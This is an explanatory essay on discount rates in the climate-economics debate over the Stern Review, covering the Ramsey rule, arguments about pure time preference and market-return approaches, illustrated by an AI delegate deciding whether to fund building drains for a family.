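# The climate dispute over social discount rates and the choice of how patient an AI delegate should be

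## Discount rates and the dispute over the Stern Review

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the value of future costs and benefits. Investors use one to value a company, governments use one to judge a dam or a railway, and climate economists have argued since 2006 over which one should govern cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The choice of rate matters most when the money is spent early and the benefits come late, as in climate policy and many of the decisions that people may hand to an AI delegate. An AI delegate is an AI system that makes decisions on behalf of a person or group (the principal).

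Suppose an AI delegate manages an apartment building for the family that owns it, and can spend $10,000 now on drains that will prevent $50,000 of flood damage in forty years. Ignoring inflation and any doubt about the flood, the avoided damage is worth about $28,700 today at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, so the delegate should install the drains. At 6% it is worth about $4,900, and the delegate should keep the money. Serious economists have defended both rates for climate change, and the delegate can't determine which to use by learning more about drains or floods.

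### Present value

Those two dollar figures are present values. The present value of a future sum is the amount today that counts as equal to it. For a benefit X that arrives in t years, with discount rate r:

present value = X / (1 + r)^t

Discounting is compound interest in reverse. At 6% a year, $4,900 grows to roughly $50,000 in forty years. Economists often replace 1/(1 + r)^t with e^(−rt), which assumes continuous compounding and gives slightly different numbers.

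Since the division repeats every year, a small difference in r has a large effect over a century. The IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives an example in its *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change: $1,000 of damage a hundred years away is valued at $370 today at a rate of 1%, and at $7.60 at 5%. Over a few years, the two rates give almost the same result. An AI delegate that manages a pension, a forest or an endowment therefore has to take the discount rate into account, while one that plans next month's purchases can ignore it.

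### Discounting goods and discounting well-being

The discounting described so far applies to money, or more exactly to consumption, which means the goods and services that people use. Discounting well-being is different, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion.

Suppose that someone alive a century from now will have a headache exactly as bad as a headache that someone has today. Anyone who holds that the later headache matters less, merely because of its date, is discounting well-being. The yearly rate at which they do so is the rate of pure time preference, δ. (AI systems that learn from a numerical reward have a cousin of δ in the discount factor γ, which shrinks reward for each step of delay.)

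Suppose $100 could go either to someone today or to someone a century from now who is seven times as rich. The richer person would benefit less from the money, which is a reason to count the later $100 for less even if both people's well-being has the same weight. The rate that applies to the money is the consumption discount rate, r. It is called the social discount rate when a public body uses it to compare costs and benefits at different dates.

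### The Ramsey rule

A short formula, which economists trace to Frank Ramsey's work on saving in the 1920s, connects the two rates. It starts from a welfare function, which gives a score to every possible future course of consumption, with higher scores for better ones. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, sets out the version on which most of the literature relies. In yearly steps it looks like this:

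V = Σ e^(−δt) · N(t) · u(c(t))

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the average person's consumption in year t, c(t), and converts it into well-being with the utility function u. It then multiplies by the number of people alive, N(t), discounts the result for delay at the rate δ, and adds up all the years.

The formula represents consumption of everything from rice to clean air as a single number. It also assumes that everyone converts consumption into well-being in the same way, and that everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount. Greaves calls that last simplification "by any standards far from innocuous", which seems right for climate change, where the worst damage falls on poor countries. It matters less for an AI delegate with a single principal, since N(t) is then 1.

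The Ramsey rule follows from asking how much consumption is worth giving up today for one extra unit in year t. Call the amount k. The well-being lost today is k times the marginal utility of consumption today, u′(c(0)), where marginal utility means the well-being that one more unit brings. The well-being gained later is u′(c(t)), shrunk by e^(−δt). (Population drops out, because a unit that a thousand people share gives each of them a thousandth.) Setting loss equal to gain yields the break-even amount:

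k = e^(−δt) · u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0))

What remains is to say how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. The usual assumption is u′(c) = c^(−η), so that 1% more consumption makes an extra unit worth about η% less. If consumption grows at the rate g, the ratio of the two marginal utilities is then e^(−ηgt), and

k = e^(−δt) · e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

But k is also, by definition, the present value of one unit of consumption t years away, which is e^(−rt). So

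r = δ + ηg

Later goods count for less because later well-being counts for less (δ), and because later people will be richer (g) and so will gain less from each extra unit (η).

If δ is 2% a year, relieving a headache a century from now counts for about 14% as much as relieving one today, compared with about 90% if δ is 0.1%.

The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. Greaves also describes a "leaky bucket" thought experiment, in which some of the money is lost when it is transferred from a richer person to a poorer one. If the richer person has £50,000 and the poorer one £20,000, a small transfer does good overall as long as the loss is less than 60% when η is 1, or less than 84% when η is 2.

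In the standard model, the single parameter η sets the aversion to inequality between generations, to inequality among people alive at the same time, and to risk. A higher η therefore doesn't always weaken the case for spending on the climate. It raises the discount rate if the future is richer, but it also gives more weight to the poor people whom climate change will hurt most and to scenarios in which everyone ends up poor. The simple Ramsey rule omits the last two effects.

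Growth, g, is an empirical quantity, but nobody knows what it will be. At 1.3% a year, people a century from now will be between three and four times as rich as people today. At 2%, they will be more than seven times as rich. Growth can also be negative, which makes the term ηg negative. If a principal is about to retire and their spending will fall by 1% a year, then with δ = 1% and η = 2, the right discount rate for their money is 1% − 2% = −1%. A dollar next year is worth slightly more to them than a dollar now because they will have less to spend.

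### The Stern Review and its critics

The British government commissioned the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change from Nicholas Stern, then head of its economic service, and published it in autumn 2006. Stern's team estimated that doing nothing would cost at least 5% of world GDP each year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20% or more, while strong action would cost about 1%. They aimed to hold greenhouse gases at around 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, estimated that this meant cutting emissions by about 3% a year, starting almost immediately.

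Most economists who had modelled the problem instead favoured what the Yale economist William Nordhaus called a climate-policy ramp, with modest cuts in the near term and much deeper ones later, when the world would be richer. Nordhaus replied to Stern within weeks in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006). He granted that the Review's results were "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size", and objected to several of its damage estimates. But he attributed its radical conclusion to discounting, and argued that more conventional rates would again support the ramp.

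A point of vocabulary can trip up anyone who reads that reply today. Nordhaus there used "social discount rate" as a name for δ, whereas most writers mean r by it. The "near-zero social discount rate" under attack was Stern's δ of 0.1%, which was an allowance for the chance of human extinction. Stern's r was well above zero. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3% a year, the Ramsey rule gives

r = 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%

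Nearly all of that comes from growth and almost none from impatience.

The 2007 version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model, DICE, used δ = 1.5% and η = 2, which gives an r of about 5.5% when growth is about 2%. Greaves lists slightly lower figures for Nordhaus's 2008 book, with δ at 1% and r at 5%. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, proposed a "trio of twos" (δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%), which gives 6%. These values were his guess at what most economists would find decent, and he said he would not defend them with citations. It's best to treat 6% as a round number for Stern's critics.

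The dispute over discount rates began before the Stern Review. In the early 1990s the economist William Cline called for strong action using δ = 0, η = 1.5 and g = 1%, which give r = 1.5%, and Nordhaus disputed the rate then too. The dispute also continued after the Review. In *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, Kelleher and Wagner (2018) found the two sides as entrenched as ever, and cited a count of more than 600 economists who had published on social discounting in leading journals in the fifteen years after 2000. The dispute has lasted because the choice of rate has such a large effect on policy advice. Kelleher writes in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* that a small change in this one technical parameter can turn advice to go slow into advice to take immediate and costly action.

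### Prescriptive and descriptive approaches

The names of the two camps, prescriptive and descriptive, come from a chapter that Kenneth Arrow, Cline, Joseph Stiglitz and three other economists wrote for the IPCC's 1996 second assessment report. In the prescriptive approach, an analyst sets the discount rate by ethical argument about how much weight later people's well-being should have and how much it should matter that they will be richer. In the descriptive approach, the analyst picks a rate that matches what people do when they save, borrow and invest.

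The two methods tend to produce different numbers. The IPCC's 1996 summary of that report gave 0.5% to 3% a year for the prescriptive approach and 3% to 6% for market returns. The corresponding figures in IPCC (2007) were around 2–3% and at least 4% after tax. Stern's 1.4% and Weitzman's 6% are near opposite ends of the 1996 ranges. The 1996 summary also described the choice of rate as "an unresolved question in economics" that "is, and will likely remain" so. *Discounting*, a passage in the IPCC's 2001 report, explains that the arithmetic of discounting is precise and that the uncertainty is about a value judgment.

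Stern is usually placed in the prescriptive camp, along with the economist Partha Dasgupta and nearly all the philosophers who have written on the question. Nordhaus and, as of 2007, Weitzman are placed in the descriptive camp. This division is a little too simple, because an analyst has to choose δ and η separately and can use a different method for each. Stern's team argued for δ on ethical grounds but, as Kelleher and Wagner recount, relied on studies of consumer behaviour for η. Dasgupta, who also favoured ethical argument, called the mixture "neither good economics nor good philosophy".

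### Paying 1% now to avoid losing 5% later

Weitzman reduced the dispute to one calculation. He set aside the large computer models and considered only two dates, today and a century from now. He then asked whether the world should give up 1% of its GDP today to avoid losing 5% of GDP at the later date.

The loss is a share of future GDP, so it grows with the economy. On Stern's figures the economy grows about 3.7-fold over the century, so a 5% loss then equals about 18% of today's GDP. Discounting at 1.4% a year reduces that to about a quarter, giving a present value of 4.5% of today's GDP, compared with a cost of 1%. On the trio of twos the economy grows more than sevenfold, and the loss equals 37% of today's GDP. But discounting at 6% a year reduces that to about 1/400, giving a present value of less than 0.1% of today's GDP.

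Both calculations are cases of one formula:

benefit / cost = 5 · exp(100(g − r))

The same formula gives ratios for Cline and Nordhaus as well.

| Parameter values | δ | η | g | r | Benefit / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 1992 | 0% | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| Stern Review, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.5 |
| Nordhaus, DICE, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.15 |
| "Trio of twos", 2007 | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.09 |

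A result above 1 means that the world should pay. The two activists' values give results well above 1, while the two critics' values give results well below it.

The choice of discount rate affects the result far more than the two sides' disagreements about cost and damage, because it changes how much a distant dollar counts by a factor of a hundred. Weitzman thought Stern's cost estimate of 1% of GDP was too low, perhaps by a factor of two or more, and noted that most analysts put the damage at 0% to 3% of GDP, compared with Stern's 5%. Yet with a cost of 2% and damage of 3%, Stern's discounting still gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.4, so the project passes. With the trio of twos, spending 1% of GDP today breaks even only if it prevents the loss of about 55% of GDP, although the formula no longer applies at that scale because it holds only for small changes to a growing economy.

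The cost-benefit calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly the risk of catastrophe. Weitzman thought this risk was the strongest reason to act, and concluded that spending on the climate is best understood as insurance. He doubted Stern's formal analysis but was not sure that Stern's advice was wrong.

The formula also makes it possible to see which parameter is responsible. What counts is the gap between r and g, and by the Ramsey rule

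r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

The project breaks even when this gap is about 1.6 percentage points. If η is 1, the gap equals δ regardless of growth. Stern set η at 1 and δ at 0.1 percent, so his gap is only 0.1 points, which Weitzman regarded as rigging the assumptions to favor the result. With η at 2 and both δ and growth at 2 percent, the gap is 4 points, of which 2 come from δ and 2 from η through the growth term, (2 − 1) × 2.

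Raising either δ or η can be enough to make the project fail. With Stern's other values unchanged, raising δ to 2% lowers the ratio from 4.5 to about 0.7. Raising η to 2 instead lowers it to 1.2, which barely passes, or to 0.6 if growth is 2% rather than 1.3%.

Most of the moral argument in the dispute has been about δ, because it seems to determine how much future people's well-being counts. Yet, as Weitzman points out, δ = 0 with η = 3 and growth of 2% also makes r equal to 6%. Someone can give every generation's well-being the same weight and still reject the project because they are reluctant to ask poorer people today to pay for richer people later. Similarly, a principal who tells an AI delegate to treat all years alike has set only δ. The delegate still needs a value for η and a forecast of how rich the family will be in forty years before it can decide about the drains.

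## Ethical arguments about pure time preference

Moral philosophers who disagree on many other questions mostly agree that δ should be zero.

1. How much a benefit matters depends on what it does for the person who gets it, and perhaps on how needy or deserving that person is.
2. The date of the benefit, taken by itself, changes none of those things.
3. Equal benefits at different dates therefore matter equally.
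4. Anyone who decides for people at different dates should weight their well-being by how much it matters.
5. So δ should be zero.

Many critics accept the first three lines and reject the fourth.

### Impartiality between dates

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, traces this view from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to Cline, Broome and Dasgupta in the climate debate. Its most famous statements condemn pure time preference more than they argue against it. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British Treasury, quote several. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed "weakness of the imagination". The economist Arthur Pigou thought that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Roy Harrod described pure time preference as "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason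 by passion". Robert Solow was more careful, writing that people "in solemn conclave assembled" should act as if the rate were zero. His claim is about public deliberation and leaves individuals free to be impatient about their own lives.

The economist Spackman (2011), in *Government discounting controversies*, complains that supporters of a near-zero δ only assert it or miss the point. That is a fair criticism of Harrod, but better arguments exist. Non-utilitarians also hold the view, although Nordhaus suggested it was peculiar to utilitarians when he traced Stern's position to the British utilitarian tradition. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the last century, also saw "no grounds for discounting future well-being" out of pure time preference. Simon Caney, another critic of utilitarianism,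 defends line 2 directly by arguing that a person's place in time makes them no more deserving and their needs no less pressing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen compared time with space. People often have stronger duties to those who live close by, such as family, pupils or patients, yet nobody concludes that well-being loses value with every mile. Spackman replies that a discount rate per yard would be useless because concern doesn't follow distance (the British may care more about New Zealanders than about the French), but that governments do favour their own citizens over foreigners. This seems to concede Parfit and Cowen's point, since it suggests that people care about their ties to others, and distance is at best a rough sign of those ties.

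Cowen also showed that a positive δ conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century with a well-being of 100 or in the next with a well-being of 101, and nobody else's life would change. The Pareto principle implies that the later life is the better outcome. But at a δ of 1% a year, a century's delay cuts the 101 to about 37, so the discounted sum is higher if she lives the earlier, worse life.

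Pure time preference also raises a problem about the past. If a δ of 1% applies in both directions, a death in 1926 was 2.7 times as bad as a death in 2026, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people will predictably disagree with their earlier selves. Greaves's example is Ben, who takes 60% off the value of a doughnut for each day he has to wait, but gives past and present doughnuts their full value. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. The single doughnut is worth 0.4 to him and the pair 0.32, so he picks the single doughnut. By Wednesday he values the doughnut he ate at 1 and the pair he gave up at 2, so he regrets the choice, as he could have predicted on Monday.

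Broome thinks that incoherence of this kind in policymaking is "not consistent with rational agency". Greaves judges it less harshly, since Ben never tries to undo his plan and only regrets it once it is too late. Time inconsistency is a worse problem, in which someone plans one thing but prefers another when the day comes, despite having learned nothing new.

A more recent argument starts from doubt about ethics. Freeman and Groom describe a 2020 result by the economist Antony Millner about planners who admit they might change their minds about the right welfare function. However much these planners disagree today, they agree about the distant future, and if zero is among the values of δ they might come to accept, their long-run δ tends to zero. Simple averaging roughly shows why. Someone who is 90% confident in a δ of 2% and 10% confident in zero gives well-being 300 years away an average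 weight of about 0.10, almost all of which comes from the 10% chance that δ is zero. Over thirty years, the same person discounts at about 1.7% a year. This kind of doubt therefore lowers δ much more for the far future than for decisions about a roof or a pension.

### A yearly chance of extinction

Stern accepted the impartiality argument and still used a δ of 0.1%, because there might be no future people to benefit. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of ending in any given year, the chance that it still exists in t years is e^(−0.001t). A benefit planned for a century from now has about a 90.5% chance of reaching somebody and a 9.5% chance of reaching nobody. If it would produce well-being w, its expected value is

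w · e^(−0.001t)

Stern's allowance for the risk of extinction has the same form as discounting well-being at 0.1% a year, so it can replace δ in the Ramsey rule. But the allowance is a probability. If Stern learned for certain that humanity would survive the next hundred years, he would, by his own reasoning, have to stop discounting well-being over that period, whereas an impatient person would continue. Evidence about asteroids, pandemics or advanced AI can raise or lower the allowance, but it has no bearing on whether a later headache matters less than an earlier one.

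Economists have called 0.1% both too high and too low. Spackman cites work done for the Stern Review which noted that humanity's survival would be remarkable if the figure had also applied in the past. (At that rate, the chance of lasting ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000.) Spackman doubts that the past is much of a guide, because people have only recently acquired the means to end civilisation. The astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that civilisation survives this century at no better than even. The economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn calculated that these odds correspond to about 0.7% a year, if the risks are outside the decision-maker's control. That would raise Stern's r from 1.4% to 2% without making him any less impartial. But 0.7% is probably too high as an extinction allowance, because Rees was talking about the end of civilisation, and survivors of a collapse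 would still have lives that could go well or badly.

The condition about control matters because if a policy reduces the chance of extinction, an analyst has to count that reduction as a benefit of the policy and can't leave the risk in a fixed discount rate.

Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, points out that extinction is one of many outside events that could stop an action from having its intended result. Stern's reasoning therefore supports a higher rate than extinction risk alone would justify. In the drains example, the city might demolish the building to widen a road. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the drains have about a two-thirds chance of still being useful in forty years. An AI delegate could estimate this risk from planning records without taking a view on the ethics of time.

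Freeman and Groom keep such probabilities out of δ and handle them in the analysis of risk. This approach is better because a single number that mixes a value judgment with a forecast is hard to update when the forecast changes.

### Partiality towards one's own time

The most serious ethical case for a positive δ rests on agent-relative reasons, which are reasons that depend on who is acting. A mother has a reason to feed her own child first, and the woman next door doesn't share it. In 1999 Arrow applied this idea to generations and quoted Rabbi Hillel: "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" Hillel's next question is who he would be if he were not for others, and Arrow meant both. A generation has duties to later people, but also a legitimate claim on its own resources. (Arrow's separate complaint, that a zero δ would require people to save most of their income, concerns what a zero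 rate leads to.)

Beckerman and Hepburn used the same idea against the Stern Review in 2007. They traced it to David Hume, said that almost everyone shares the preference, and accused the Review of avoiding the main ethical question. Stern granted in 2008 that this was the only ethical argument for a positive δ that had some force.

Mogensen explains how this view avoids the impartiality argument. Someone can care most about their spouse without believing that other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, a generation can accept that equal benefits matter equally, whenever they occur, and still give extra weight to people close to it. Line 4 of the argument therefore fails even though line 3 is left intact.

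The usual reply, which Greaves attributes to Cowen, Parfit, Caney and Nick Beckstead, is that equal value does not imply a duty to maximise total value. Someone who thinks morality allows people to favour themselves can keep δ at zero in the measure of value and state that permission separately. Defenders of a positive δ answer that they use the welfare function to rank a particular generation's options by how advisable they are, not to measure impartial value.

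It matters whether partiality is built into the discount rate or treated as a separate permission, because a separate permission can have limits that a discount rate lacks. Parfit thought that special ties make no difference when someone is inflicting grave harm, so partiality could not justify discounting such harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger.

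Even if partiality is legitimate, does it support a constant yearly rate? Parfit thought not, and he was right. People owe something even to strangers. The extra concern they have for their children fades over the generations, but once it has gone there is nothing left to fade, and a remote descendant then counts as much as a stranger does. In symbols, the weight on well-being t years from now is

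w(t) = s + (1 − s) · k(t)

where s is the weight that a generation gives to a living stranger, compared with 1 for itself, and k(t) is closeness, which falls from 1 towards 0. Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is 0.1 and that closeness halves every thirty years.

| Years from now | Weight with fading partiality | Yearly rate at that date | Weight at a constant 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.1% | 1 |
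| 30 | 0.55 | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 1.2% | 0.15 |
| 150 | 0.13 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.02% | 0.002 |

The two sets of weights are similar for the first century. On these assumptions, fading partiality implies an average δ of about 1.7% over a hundred years, slightly above the 1.5% that Nordhaus used. After three centuries the weights differ greatly. The constant rate then gives one person alive today the same weight as more than 500 descendants, although the same decision-maker would give up one of their own for ten living strangers.

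Mogensen applies this test to a δ of 1.5% over 500 years. That rate is acceptable only to someone who would put one of their own ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen calls "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Mogensen suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. At a constant 1.5%, it falls below that floor after about 420 years, and below a floor of 1/10 after about 155.

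A declining δ has its own drawback, which is that it leads to time inconsistency. Mogensen doubts that this is a fault in a society. Two people who disagree are not being inconsistent, and successive generations are different people with different children to care about.

The kinship argument has another limit, which matters especially for climate policy. Rich countries can spend money on helping poor people abroad today, or on protecting poor people in the same countries from climate damage a century from now. Most citizens of rich countries are related to neither group, so kinship gives them no reason to give one group less weight than the other, and δ is zero for that choice.

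Mogensen's solution is to treat all living people as a single decision-maker. Suppose that two mothers can together save exactly two of three drowning people: the son of one, the daughter of the other, and a stranger to both. Neither mother alone has a reason to prefer saving the son and the daughter over saving her own child and the stranger, but together they do. Similarly, all living people as a group may have a reason to favour the next generation over later ones, since everyone in the next generation is a child of somebody in the group.

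This clever argument would allow a single rate for everybody, but not a steep one. Mogensen concedes that the group has no living strangers only because nobody has found any. If explorers discovered humans on another planet, few people would think that one of us was worth 1,710 of them. In the magazine Resources, after the paper with Beckerman, Hepburn also set out the reply to their own objection: an analysis of a global problem should not favour one nation over another, or people alive now over people alive in 2050.

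Partiality therefore permits discounting for a few generations, at a rate that falls towards zero. This is a respectable defence of something like Nordhaus's δ over a century, at least for effects on a generation's own descendants. It can't justify a constant rate for nuclear waste or species extinction.

### Infinitely many generations

In the 1960s the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond found a different reason to discount. If the future has no end, the undiscounted sum of well-being can be infinite, which makes it useless for ranking outcomes. For example, let each number in a stream stand for the well-being of one generation. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … both have infinite sums, although the second is better for half of all generations and worse for none.

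One might hope that some cleverer ranking would do better. It would have to satisfy four conditions that all look reasonable:

- **Completeness.** For any two streams, one is better or they are equally good, and these judgments fit together in a single order.
- **Pareto.** If at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the stream is better.
- **Equal treatment.** Swapping the well-being of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
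- **Continuity.** If a series of streams comes ever closer to some final stream, and every stream in the series is at least as good as X, then the final stream is at least as good as X.

No ranking satisfies all four. Let X be the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which gives one unit to the first generation and nothing to anyone else. By equal treatment, giving the unit to any later generation instead is just as good. As the unit moves later, the streams approach 0, 0, 0, …, because they match it for more and more generations. So by continuity, the stream in which nobody gets anything is at least as good as X. But by Pareto, X is better. Discounting avoids the contradiction by giving up equal treatment, since the unit is then worth less the later it arrives.

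Koopmans didn't assume equal treatment, and derived a positive δ from other conditions. Stationarity means that if two futures begin with the same year, deleting that year and moving everything else one year earlier doesn't change which is better. Separability means that how well people do in one period doesn't affect the comparison of what happens in other periods. The remaining conditions are continuity and a requirement that the early years make some difference.

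Mintz-Woo sees this as an ethical route to discounting, in which people test each axiom against their moral intuitions and then accept what follows. But equal treatment is also a moral intuition, and a stronger one than continuity. In the proof above, continuity means that whatever happens far enough in the future makes almost no difference, which is close to assuming impatience at the start. A stricter version counts two streams as close only if every generation does about equally well in both. The contradiction survives, but the proof then requires ignoring tiny losses to a great many generations, which someone who cares about the total has no reason to do, because those losses always add up to a whole unit.

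The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking can treat all generations equally if it only has to satisfy a weaker kind of continuity. The economist Christian Gollier doubts that anyone needs to rank all possible futures, since a government only has to know whether a project improves on what would happen otherwise. Greaves objects that a government may be unable to determine even this from undiscounted sums. It can when the project's effects eventually die out, because the difference between the two futures is then finite.

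In practice, Stern's extinction allowance already removes the problem. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, a world that would otherwise enjoy one unit of well-being a year for ever has an expected total of about 1,000 units, which is finite without any impatience. Anyone who still wants a positive δ for mathematical reasons can use any positive number, however small, as Dasgupta observes. Greaves gives the example of 10^(−100)% a year. The results of Koopmans and Diamond show that perfect impartiality over an endless future creates logical difficulties, but they give no reason to choose 1.5% over 0.1%.

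### Zero in the formula, fairness outside it

Much of the recent work concerns where in an analysis a zero δ belongs. Freeman and Groom give the example of an economy with no growth and no risk, in which a planner with a δ of zero is indifferent between a hospital today and an identical one in 140 years, or in 1,000. That seems wrong, though partly because of things the example rules out, such as the chance that nobody ever builds the later hospital. They call a positive δ a blunt solution. At 0.5%, one hospital now is worth about two in 140 years.

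Freeman and Groom discuss an alternative from Kelleher's *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). The analyst keeps δ at zero, accepts that the welfare calculation covers only part of what matters, and uses a separate process to check whether the result puts an unfair burden on people alive now. This keeps the calculation impartial and makes the concern about fairness explicit. Freeman and Groom worry that no institution will reliably carry out the check, in which case a small positive δ may serve as a rough safeguard. They recommend 0.5%, partly because expert surveys support it.

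Kelleher also wants climate economists to adopt a different foundation. In a note he wrote for *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social Cost of Carbon"*, by the blogger Zeringue (2025), he commends a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society both follow the standard rules for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the social ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which could be equal or could be smaller for people born later, so anyone who wants a δ of zero still needs the impartiality argument.

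Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, argues that some economists who use a positive δ aren't making a moral judgment with it. In certain market models, δ describes how quickly people's concern for their own descendants falls off, and the modeller uses it to find an efficient outcome. Kelleher thinks Nordhaus may be doing this. If so, Ramsey's criticism doesn't apply to Nordhaus's δ, and a critic should ask instead why policy ought to aim at that particular outcome.

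### One person's affairs and other people's lives

Suppose that an AI delegate manages a woman's savings for her old age. Nobody else gains or loses much, so impartiality between people is not at issue. The question is whether it is irrational for her to care less about her well-being at seventy than at forty. Pigou and Ramsey thought so, and Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, still defends zero discounting as the standard of rationality. But Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, argues that even discounting at a changing rate is often rational. Podgorski remarks in *Rationality and Time Bias* that common sense approves of some ways of caring about time and not others, but that it is surprisingly hard to say why.

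Since this question is unsettled, a delegate that imposed a zero δ on her would override a preference that harms no one else. A government that discounts the well-being of people in 2126 is different, because those people can't object.

The argument from foreseeable regret, by contrast, is stronger for one person than for a society. Mogensen excused inconsistency in societies on the grounds that successive generations are different people. The woman can't use this excuse unless she accepts Parfit's view that a person's later selves are only loosely connected to the present one. Stern's reasoning about extinction applies easily to her, with her own chance of dying in place of humanity's chance of extinction. But if her money would go to her children, her death would only change who receives the benefit, and the question of partiality would arise again.

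The argument for partiality between generations applies only when a choice affects other people. The permission to be partial belongs to the principal, not to the AI delegate, which has no children of its own. As Mogensen says, morality allows people to favour themselves over their descendants but doesn't require it. Some parents favour their children instead, so the delegate has to ask what its principal wants. The results about infinite streams have no bearing on a single life, and hardly any on a perpetual endowment, because it too has some chance of ending each year.

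The drains fall in between. In forty years the owners may be dead and the building may belong to their children, and it is up to the family to decide how much weight to give the children. If the flood would also ruin the belongings of whoever is renting the ground floor by then, the family's impatience doesn't determine how much those losses count.

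## Setting the rate from market returns

Nordhaus considered most of the moral argument about δ irrelevant. People can help their descendants by leaving them factories, schools, medical knowledge or money as well as a cooler planet. If schools would help those descendants more than early emissions cuts, someone who cares a great deal about them has even more reason to build the schools. On this view, the discount rate should equal the return on the best alternative investment.

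### What else the money could do

Kelleher illustrates the argument with a climate project that costs a government $100 today and brings $1,000 of benefits in a hundred years. If markets pay 6% a year after inflation, the government could invest the $100 instead and have more than $30,000 to hand over then. Or it could invest about $3, which would grow to $1,000, and spend the other $97 on something else. Discounting at 6% is a quick way to make this comparison. It gives the $1,000 a present value of about $3, so the project isn't worth $100.

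This reasoning doesn't depend on δ. Even a government that cared only about the people of 2126 would do better to choose the fund, provided the fund survived and those people received it. The same reasoning applies to the drains. At 6% a year, the AI delegate could turn the family's $10,000 into about $103,000 over forty years, enough to pay for the $50,000 of flood damage twice. In safe bonds at 1.5%, the money would grow to only about $18,000, so the drains would be the better investment.

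In the 2007 version of his reply to Stern, Nordhaus extended the argument to whole generations with what he called a fiscal policy experiment. In it, people today make the emissions cuts that look best at market returns and borrow enough to keep their own consumption unchanged. The debt grows at the market rate, and the generations after the first fifty years repay it. As Kelleher recounts, those generations are still better off, because each cut earns at least the market return in avoided damage, which covers its share of the debt with interest.

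Stern's much deeper early cuts, if paid for by borrowing, would leave the later generations he wanted to protect poorer than Nordhaus's slower policy would. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, it is worth spending $100 today to prevent a little over $400 of damage a century from now. But if people borrow that $100 at 5.5%, their descendants will avoid $400 of damage and owe about $21,000.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a low discount rate automatically favours the future, but it depends on the cuts being financed by debt. If people today pay for deep cuts by consuming less, as Stern proposed, their descendants get the benefit and owe nothing. The fund would help those descendants more efficiently than deep cuts, but only if someone sets it up and later governments leave it alone for a century.

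The experiment also supports some action on climate change. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, reports a related argument by the economist Duncan Foley that the present course is wasteful because emitters don't pay for the harm they cause, so it must in principle be possible to correct it and leave everyone better off. Borrowing from later generations is one way to do so.

Nordhaus's second complaint was about authority. He accused Stern's team of "Government House" utilitarianism, a phrase the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams had used for a society in which a utilitarian elite rules over people who may not share its beliefs. The world's savers and borrowers have never agreed to a δ of 0.1%, and Nordhaus dismissed interest rates "prescribed by philosophers, economists, or the British government" as irrelevant. Weitzman agreed that economists should keep their own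 tastes out of their work, and thought Stern's team should at least have tried to infer how the public weighs the future. The complaint would be stronger against an AI developer that built its own view of δ into a delegate with millions of principals.

### One observed return and two unknowns

To show how much discounting mattered, Nordhaus ran his DICE model three times in 2007 and compared the carbon prices that it recommended for 2015. With his own values, δ = 1.5% and η = 2, the best price was $35 per ton of carbon. With Stern's, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, it was $360. In the last run he kept Stern's δ but raised η to 3, and the price fell back to $36. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so $35 per ton of carbon is a little under $10 per ton of carbon dioxide.)

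The last run is the most instructive, because it combines almost perfect impartiality between generations with almost exactly Nordhaus's original policy. The explanation lies in the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg. As Nordhaus points out, an economist can observe two of its quantities, the return on capital and the growth rate, and has to choose the other two. If capital returns 5.5% and growth is 2%, then

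5.5 = δ + 2η

Anyone who wants to match the market can choose either δ or η freely, but this equation then determines the other. If η is 1, δ must be 3.5%, and if η is 3, δ must be −0.5%. Stern's choice of η = 1 and δ = 0.1% gives an r of about 2.1%, far below the return that Nordhaus wanted to match.

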